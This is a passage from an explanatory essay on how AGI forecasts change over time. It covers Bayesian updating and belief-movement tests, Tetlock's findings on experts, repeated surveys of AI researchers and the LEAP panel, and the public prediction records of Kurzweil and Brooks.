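Some views do imply that worry will probably increase. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. But if her estimate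 of the risk jumps to 50%, the approach of AGI can't fully explain the change.

All this assumes that the forecaster trusts her future judgement. A person who is afraid of flying may know that she will greatly overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate today.

### Why median dates don't follow the same rule

Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year can be 97% sure that, a year from now, her median date will be a year later. This is consistent with the rule, which applies to the probability of a fixed event. Suppose the event is AGI arriving within 23 years of today, which she gives a 50.4% chance. There is a 97% chance that the first year will pass without AGI, and her probability will fall to 48.8%. There is a 3% chance that AGI will arrive that year, and her probability will rise to 100%. Weighted by their chances,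 the two outcomes average 50.4%.

A more extreme case shows how far a median can be from its expected future value. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new method has a 60% chance of working, and that AGI will arrive in year 10 if it works and in year 60 if it doesn't. Her median today is year 10. When she learns whether the method works, her median will either stay there or move 50 years later, so it can't move earlier. Her probability of AGI by year 20 is 60% today and will become either 100% or 0%, so its expected future value is also 60%.

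The mean date does follow the rule. In this example it is year 30 today, and its future values of 10 and 60 also average 30. But many forecasters think AGI might never arrive, which leaves them without a finite mean date. It is therefore much better to judge a revision by comparing someone's probability for the same year, such as 2040, before and after the revision.

### Measuring excess movement

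A forecaster who changes her mind should on average become more certain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

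The proof is short. When a probability moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average of *q* is *p*, by the rule against predictable revisions, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both will be heads. That probability starts at 1/4, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands on tails, the probability drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it lands on heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and the second toss then moves it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

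Petra, an invented forecaster, changes her probability of HLMI by 2040 from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.6. She has changed her mind a good deal, with a movement of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22. She is also less sure than when she started, since her uncertainty has risen by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.24.

This proves little, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average, over all the ways events could have gone. Petra may have reacted correctly to three real surprises. One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a rational forecaster who starts at 0.2 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2. Petra would need about 30 revisions of this size to exceed that.

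A single path with very little movement proves even less. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster who gives it a 3% chance each year will gradually lower her probability that it comes within the original 23 years from about 50% to zero, with a total movement of only about 0.01. This is far below the expected 0.25, but she has done nothing wrong, because 0.25 is an average that also includes the cases in which AGI arrives and her probability jumps to 100%.

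With many forecasters and many questions, these accidents tend to cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, so they changed their forecasts more than what they learned justified. People who showed excess movement in one half of a year tended to show it in the other half too, which suggests that it is partly a personal habit. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports that movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty in a nationally representative survey of wage expectations.

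The test is of limited use for dates because they have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin can judge whether a change in probability is large because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. A forecaster whose mean date moves back and forth between 2035 and 2045 may be reasonable if she also gives a small chance to dates centuries away, so an analyst would need to know how widely she spreads her probability.

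### How experts react when they are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts tend to change their minds too little after a failed prediction. His book *Expert Political Judgment* reports a study that began in the 1980s. The study covered 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, according to Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It*.

In one part of the study, experts said how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. With these answers, Tetlock could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known, and compare this with how much it did change. The standard is fair because it uses the experts' own statements.

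Tetlock used an old metaphor to divide the experts into "hedgehogs" and "foxes." He told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs try to fit everything into one big framework, while foxes know many little things and take ideas from wherever they find them. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%. Hedgehogs sometimes revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

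Nils should have lowered his confidence in his theory from 80% to 30%. A typical fox would have lowered it only to about 50%, and a typical hedgehog to about 70%. These figures are based on averages from political forecasting. An expert may have good reasons for moving less than Bayes' rule requires, for instance if the outcome shows her that her original likelihoods were wrong. But such reasons would have to apply to hedgehogs much more often than to foxes to explain the gap.

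People move too little in Tetlock's study and too much in Augenblick and Rabin's, and the strength of the evidence may explain the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to each minor benchmark result and underreact to a failed deadline or a major breakthrough.

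### Small and frequent revisions

The most accurate geopolitical forecasters revise often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski et al., 2020) studied 515 people who worked alone in the IARPA tournament between 2011 and 2015. They chose from 481 questions, open for a median of 81 days, and could change their answers at any time. They made an average of two forecasts per question, including the first, and each revision moved the probability by an average of 20 percentage points.

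The team measured each person's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. The table splits people at the median for how much and how often they revised. It uses a version of the Brier score in which someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Revisions | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
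| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

The size and frequency of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often were no better at the start, but they followed the news more closely and became more accurate as the deadline approached. People who actively re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate. Superforecasters, whom the team analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points.

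Small revisions were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, so it doesn't follow that people should force themselves to make smaller ones. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, the final scores became up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%, and 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions.

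The tournament's organisers also ran an experiment, giving a random half of the participants about an hour of training on base rates and how to combine sources. Trained forecasters were about 8% to 10% more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller on average. They also revised about 15% more often, although that difference could be due to chance. The training didn't tell people to make small revisions, so the trained forecasters' revisions were probably smaller because they had started from better estimates.

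### Do these findings apply to forecasts of AGI?

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where a single announcement can settle most of the question. Geopolitical news in the tournament often arrived as small clues. AI news combines a steady flow of minor results with occasional surprises, such as o3's score on FrontierMath. A forecaster who never made a large revision would probably react too little to those surprises.

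A harder problem is that the study gives no direct evidence about questions that stay open for decades. A typical question in the tournament closed after about three months, so the researchers could check that people who made small revisions had started with good forecasts. Nobody can check this yet for AGI. A forecaster who moves her probability by one point a year may have judged the evidence well from the start, or she may be one of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Frequent revision may be a better sign, since it at least suggests she is following the news.

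The mathematics also gives a rough size for revisions on long questions. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050 has an uncertainty of 0.25, so her expected movement between now and then is also 0.25. If she revises every month for 24 years and news arrives at a steady rate, her typical revision should be about three percentage points (the square root of 0.25 / 288). A much larger change would be reasonable in a month with a real breakthrough. But if she moved by ten points every month, her movement would reach 0.25 in about two years, and on average she should be nearly certain of the answer by then.

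## How have the same groups changed their forecasts when asked again?

A survey's date can move because people change their minds or because different people answer. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the year by which AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2042, but each survey questioned a new sample. Studies that question the same people twice are rarer and have found smaller or less certain changes. In one, a group of researchers moved their date later, though the change may be due to chance. In another, experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of how much AI will change society by 2040.

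A change in a group's average forecast can be misleading unless each person's earlier and later answers are compared. Suppose ten researchers all expect HLMI in 2060, and five of them retire. If their replacements expect it in 2040, the average date moves ten years earlier even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable forecasts with the same person's earlier answer. As far as they knew, no one had surveyed the same people twice about AI progress before. The 49 researchers saw the same definition of HLMI and the same question format both times, so a change of wording can't explain any change in their forecasts.

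Three years later, their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait had grown from 46 years to 57. Based on the curve for the whole 2016 sample, three years without HLMI should move the median only about two years later. The remaining 12 years would need some other explanation, such as disappointing news about AI or a different reading of the question.

They may also be luck. A *randomisation test* shuffles the labels "2016" and "2019" many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Using this kind of test and others, Zhang and colleagues found that the shift was not statistically significant, probably because the group had only 49 people. Suppose that individual researchers' waits change between surveys with a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale (a factor of about 2.7 in either direction). With 49 people, the margin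 of error for the average change would then run from 24% shorter to 32% longer, a range that includes the 24% increase in this study.

The 50% dates of the two full samples hardly differed (2058 for 2016 and 2060 for 2019). This could mean that the people questioned twice had come to expect HLMI later than the rest of their field, while the forecast of the field as a whole had barely changed. However, the new respondents were given an easier definition of HLMI, which could account for some of the 16 years between 2060 and 2076.

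Only 14% of the 49 people who answered again had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia gave much earlier dates in 2016, so having fewer of them may be why the 49 started with a slightly later date than the full sample. This can't explain why the same 49 people gave later dates when asked again, but it makes them a poorer guide to how everyone else's views changed.

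Researchers' forecasts for some individual tasks moved earlier even though their dates for HLMI stayed stable. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and the new sample in 2019 gave 2034. The 2019 respondents were also more optimistic about composing a Top-40 song and assembling any LEGO set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change for novels might reflect advances in language processing from the *transformer*, the neural-network design behind today's language models. These shifts are consistent with a stable HLMI date because HLMI requires AI to do even the hardest task, and progress in writing is little evidence of when a robot will be able to wire a house.

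### Impact by 2040

LEAP repeated one of its questions for the first time in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists had first answered it in the summer of 2025. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale that the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Panellists divide 100% among the levels AI might reach by 2040. The table shows the average 2026 answers that the Forecasting Research Institute reports, except for the first row, which is calculated from the others.

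| Level AI reaches by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7, "technology of the decade") | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The Institute measured changes using each person's expected level, the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person gave them. Someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The Institute then compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and did the same for the public.

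| Group | Expected level, mid-2025 | Expected level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to an expert moving 20 percentage points of probability from one level to the next level up, which is a noticeable change for nine months. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far and closed about half of their gap with the experts. In 2025 the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought a technology of the decade was the most likely outcome, but by 2026 the largest share (43%) chose a technology of the century. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

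The direction of the change makes sense, because AI had progressed faster than the panel's median forecasts on most of the questions scored by then. Superforecasters may have moved further because they had expected less progress than the experts on many of LEAP's earlier questions, and so had more to correct. The wave's results don't test this explanation, though.

The Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. That range can include large changes of mind, because one point is the whole distance between credit cards and electricity. A panellist who moved half of her probability from level 7 to level 8 would have changed her mind a great deal and still count among the 74%. It is more surprising that a quarter of participants moved by more than a point. Of the 264 participants, 15% (about 40 people) moved upwards by that much and 11% (about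 29) moved downwards.

Some of those large moves are probably noise. The scale is loosely defined, and a person unsure what would make AI comparable to agriculture might answer 7.4 one summer and 8.6 the following spring without having learned anything. The Institute could estimate this noise by asking some panellists again after a few weeks, before much has happened. Random error tends to cancel out in the averages, so the rises for the two groups are more reliable than any count of individuals who moved. But the averages only cover people who stayed on the panel. LEAP's early waves included 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, and the comparison includes about two-thirds as many people.

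The scale measures the size of AI's effect by a fixed year, so a higher forecast doesn't directly show that anyone expects AGI sooner. A forecaster could raise her estimate because firms are adopting existing systems faster than she expected. Still, the top two levels come close to the definition of transformative AI, since level 9 means an effect as large as agriculture's. If those two levels count as transformative, the experts give about a 35% chance that AI will have transformed society by 2040.

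### LEAP's first dates for AGI

The Institute repeated its question about impact, but the panel gave AGI dates for the first time in this wave, despite the announcement's title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It is therefore too early to say how the panel revises those dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date is 2047.

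The dates are later without the assumption of agreement before 2100. If the chance of that agreement is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. Combining medians this way is rough, but it gives a better idea of when the typical expert would expect AGI unconditionally.

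LEAP's definition of AGI is also strict, because it limits cost and compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the announcement instead describes a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't mention cost or require success in every occupation. Anyone comparing these dates with a later wave will need to check which wording the panellists saw.

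The answers about AGI and about AI's impact don't fit together neatly. Multiplying the medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), well below the 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040. Part of the difference may come from comparing medians with averages, since a few very high answers can pull up an average. But experts may also think AI could transform society while still failing the test for AGI in a few occupations.

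### Four rounds of researchers

ESPAI has the longest record of nearly identical questions about HLMI. The 2022 round repeated almost all of the 2016 questions and again surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The table also gives the number of years from each survey to its forecast date, which shows how the forecasts changed relative to the survey year.

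| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| June–August 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 38 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, notes that the 2024 results appeared only in September 2026. The 2042 date was therefore 21 months old when it became public and can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

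Before 2022, forecasts in similar surveys had, if anything, been moving later. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys about HLMI or AGI, the earliest published in 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. The comparison is loose because the surveys used different definitions and sampled different kinds of people, but it makes the shift to earlier dates after 2022 more striking.

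The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though six years had passed without HLMI. If one person had held the 2016 forecast and then learned only that, their median should have moved about four years later, to 2065. The 2022 median was 2060, so AI progress had slightly more than offset the delay.

The change by 2023 looks less dramatic as a probability than as a date. The 2016 curve, updated for seven years without HLMI, gives a 31% chance that it arrives by 2047, while the 2023 respondents gave 50%. Moving from 31% to 50% requires evidence about 2.2 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't. Seven years that included the first widely used chatbots could reasonably provide that much evidence, so the revision wasn't obviously excessive. However, this calculation treats two samples as though they were one person, and it doesn't test whether the 2016 forecast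 was sensible.

### Different people or different news?

AI Impacts called the interval between the 2022 and 2023 surveys "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and the public began to discuss AI far more. Over those months, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. Over the next interval, also about fourteen months, the HLMI date moved only another five years earlier.

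The timing suggests that the new systems changed researchers' minds, but the sample also changed in 2023. AI Impacts surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two, adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It also offered payment to one random group of 1,003 authors and not to another, to test whether payment would attract more respondents, and then paid everyone $50. Both changes could have brought in people who would not have answered in 2022.

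Country of education has had the clearest effect on dates of any difference between respondents that surveys have measured, but the effect is too small to explain the shift. In 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample had grown by ten percentage points, the combined date would have moved roughly one year earlier. Even if their share had gone from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years, less than the 13 that need explaining. In 2016 the gap between Asia and North America was 44 years, but even with a gap that large, the share educated in Asia would have had to grow by about 30 percentage points to explain the shift.

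AI Impacts also found that forecasts for most of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys had moved earlier, so the HLMI result is unlikely to be a fluke of one question. The sample may still have been more optimistic, since that would also move most of the forecasts earlier. The best comparison is between NeurIPS and ICML authors in each round, because all the 2022 respondents came from those two venues.

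AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2023 and 2024, so a change of venues can't explain the five-year difference between the two forecasts. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so the people who replied in 2024 may have been less representative, but their answers to questions that don't involve dates suggest otherwise.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more | 70% | 72% |
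| AI-generated false information is a substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 83% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 38% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35% | 34% |

Some of these figures would probably have changed more if the 2024 survey had attracted a very different group. This makes a real change of opinion more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the two samples had the same views on timing. The change might even be larger than the survey shows, because staff at the leading AI companies were under-represented. If they expect HLMI sooner than others do, having too few of them in the sample makes the combined date later.

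Researchers who join the field between rounds are harder to account for. As they enter and others leave, the survey's forecast date can move earlier without anyone revising a forecast. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so many were not working in it when AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016. Someone who began a PhD in 2021 because language models seemed exciting may have expected HLMI by 2045 from the start. The 2016 survey found no clear effect of seniority on dates, which counts against a large effect of this kind. But that result may not apply to people who entered AI in 2021, because they chose it in different circumstances from those who entered in 2010.

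Earlier rounds may also influence later ones. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the paper on the 2016 results was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Some later respondents must have seen its headline date before they gave their own. A researcher with no settled view might start from the published date and adjust it a little, which would make each round resemble the last and understate how far opinion had moved.

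Medians can also exaggerate a change, particularly when people answer in round numbers. ESPAI respondents estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general version of this question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If 51 people in 100 answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if just two people move from 5% to 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51% across all the versions. Respondents may have become somewhat more worried, but the doubled median overstates the change.

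### Moving in opposite directions

Groups that follow the same news can revise their forecasts in opposite directions, and so can people on the same panel, as LEAP's 40 sharp rises and 29 sharp falls suggest. This doesn't necessarily mean that one side has made a mistake, because whether news is good depends on what a forecaster expected.

Rosa and Samir are two invented forecasters. Rosa gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, and Samir gives it 20%. An AI system then scores 40% on a hard new benchmark. Rosa thought the best systems would already score about 70% if AGI were near. She considers a score of about 40% half as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't, so her probability falls to 33%. Samir expected scores to stay near 20% unless AGI was close. He considers the result twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't, so his probability rises, also to 33%.

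Forecasts of different events can also move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while its date for full automation of labour moved more than 25 years later, to 2164. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to each question, so the two groups had much the same training and had seen the same six years of AI research. The split may only reflect the difficulty of estimating a date more than a century away, where small differences in the answers produce large differences in the fitted curve.

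The same progress can also move a near forecast later and a distant one earlier. Suppose Tess is forecasting a modest kind of general AI and gives it a 30% chance of arriving each year, so her median is 1.9 years away. Umar is forecasting something much harder, with a 3% chance each year and a median 22.8 years away. A year passes in which neither arrives, but progress is good enough for both to raise their yearly chance by a third, to 40% and 4%. Measured from the original starting point, Tess's median is now 2.4 years and Umar's is 18. Her date has moved later and his has moved earlier, though both have become more optimistic about the pace of research. This happens because a year's delay is large compared with the two years she expected to wait, but small compared with the more than twenty he expected.

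This makes it risky to compare LEAP or ESPAI with an open forecasting site such as Metaculus, particularly if the site's question sets a lower bar and has a much nearer date. The people forecasting on an open site can also change at any time. If five people forecast 2027, 2028, 2029, 2032 and 2040, the median is 2029. Two newcomers who say 2034 and 2036 move it to 2032, even if none of the original five change their forecasts. Someone who wants to know whether a crowd has become more pessimistic should therefore follow the people who forecast both times, and compare the probabilities they give for one fixed year.

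## How have people with decades of public predictions changed their views?

When the same person makes public predictions for decades, a change in the predicted date can't come from a change in who was asked. Five well-known forecasters have responded very differently as the years passed. Ray Kurzweil has expected human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg has given it a 50% chance by 2028 since about 2009. Vernor Vinge's main deadline passed in 2023. Rodney Brooks published a list of late dates in 2018 and now thinks many of them were too early. Geoffrey Hinton cut his estimate by decades in 2023.

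### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil, an American inventor, bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the power and price of information technology improve exponentially whatever happens in politics or the economy. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he first predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In 1999 he narrowed this to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029.

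In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil added a date of 2045 for the Singularity, by which he means a vast expansion of human intelligence as people merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that date and his earlier prediction of human-level AI by 2029. He gives single years without probabilities, so nobody can say how surprised he should be if 2029 passes without human-level AI.

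Kurzweil has also allowed for being a few years off. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) describes a film he was making in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to someone who expects AI in 2500, but less useful to someone who has to plan for a particular year.

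Between 2001 and 2016, he moved another of his dates 18 years later. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people's remaining lifespans would stop shrinking. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, according to Luu's *futurist predictions*.

### Who marks the predictions?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009, which several people, including Kurzweil, have since graded. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. Adding the first two groups gives the 86% accuracy that his admirers often quote.

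He reached such a high score partly by interpreting some predictions loosely. He counted his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He marked his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies as essentially correct, after including the printer on a person's desk and suggesting that each processor core was a separate computer. He was sometimes stricter. He gave himself only partial credit for predicting that doctors would almost always use pattern-recognition software in diagnosis, because its use was not that common.

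Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the MIRI dataset, asked other people to rate the predictions in the same book. For his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated 172 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One rated all 172. A second group, recruited through a website where people earned points for good works, gave harsher ratings. Volunteers later used the same scale for 105 predictions about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

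| Who graded | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap for 2009 comes from how the graders divided the text, but this can't explain most of it. A sentence with three claims could be one prediction or three, and if Kurzweil treated a failed passage as a single error, splitting it would lower his score. If all 25 extra items on Armstrong's list came from splitting passages that Kurzweil already considered less than correct, his score would still be 74% (127 / 172). Also removing the credit for predictions that came true a year or two late would lower it to 67% (115 / 172), still far above the volunteers' 42%.

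The rest must come mostly from how people read the words and what they knew about technology in 2009. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that Kurzweil took "common" to mean something like "available". For example, Kurzweil had predicted that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime medical records. He marked this correct because he hadn't said the practice would be widespread, though he cited a survey in which only 38% of American doctors used even partial electronic records. The volunteers may also not have heard of some of the products he cites. Another reader proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many would change their marks, which would help separate ignorance from disagreement.

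The volunteers had less to gain from the result, so their scores are more trustworthy, but even these are hard to interpret. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% correct is much better than chance, but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. Armstrong's readers asked what score chance would produce. Kurzweil wrongly predicted that smart roads would be in use for long journeys, which was a bold claim. He also correctly predicted that most local roads would still be conventional, but nearly anyone could have done so. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trends in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

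Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, with more than half plainly false. All the volunteers rejected his claims that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that convincing artificial touch would be widely available. One reader of the earlier assessment thought that he had expected too much of hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including speech recognition, translation and the wide use of neural networks. If so, his overall score may understate his skill at predicting AI, but testing this would require scoring the software predictions separately.

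Luu's accuracy figure is lower still, at 7%. He graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia that an article had cited to support the 86% claim. His figure isn't directly comparable with the other scores because he used a different list and graded it alone.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who described Pattie Maes's plot of immortality predictions, also scores his own predictions. On New Year's Day 2018, he argued in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstration. He listed predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He has never changed their original wording.

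He dates most of the predictions "no earlier than" or "by" a given year. He labels others "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He doesn't give a date for AGI by name. The nearest equivalent is a robot that understands its own existence, or understands people as well as a six-year-old does, and he doesn't expect one before 2050. He expects a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048.

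In his latest January review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He had expected companies to sell a conversational agent with long-term memory of its context by 2025, and he concedes this was too early. He thinks language models still lack a proper memory for past events.

Brooks did better on the timing of language models. In 2018 he wrote that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Language models became that next big thing in 2023, and their key paper had appeared in 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the year and had no idea that the breakthrough would be language models.

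His most disputable self-assessment concerns driverless taxis. He had predicted that no major American city would have a service before 2032 that let passengers freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He still didn't count his prediction as failed, because remote staff help the cars out of difficulty and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants.

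He has some evidence for this. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions. But in 2018 most people would have taken his prediction to mean that they couldn't order a car with nobody at the wheel until the 2030s, and they were able to order one years before then.

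Kurzweil and Brooks each grade their own predictions in a way that favors them. Kurzweil predicts that technologies will arrive early, and he reads his definitions loosely enough to count a music player on a sleeve as a computer in clothing. Brooks, who predicts late arrivals, reads his definitions strictly and doesn't count a taxi with remote helpers as driverless. An independent panel could test how much this matters by grading both men's predictions under the same rules.

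Brooks predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He has since agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless taxis, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. He made the change in a mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), and still expects to be right. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026. If it meets that target, it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

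The form of his predictions also helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct however late the event happens, and even if it never happens. In the 2026 review, Brooks judged seven predictions before their deadlines. He marks the six "no earlier than" predictions as correct and admits that the seventh, that companies would be taking tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. His record is good evidence that many technologies arrive later than their promoters claim, but much weaker evidence that he knows when they will arrive.

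Brooks doesn't change his original dates, so his changes of mind appear in his comments. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) quotes him as expecting progress to be even slower than he had thought in 2018. A year later, he warned that another AI winter might be just around the corner (Hiltzik, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). It hadn't come by January 2026, when Brooks described popular excitement about AI as at its peak and investment as massive.

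Brooks has also added five predictions for the years to 2036. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots on the market will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands. This will be harder to score than a predicted date, especially since he says dexterity could improve a lot and still be pathetic. Brooks has far more experience of building robots than most forecasters, but he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt humanoid ones.

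### Vinge's thirty years

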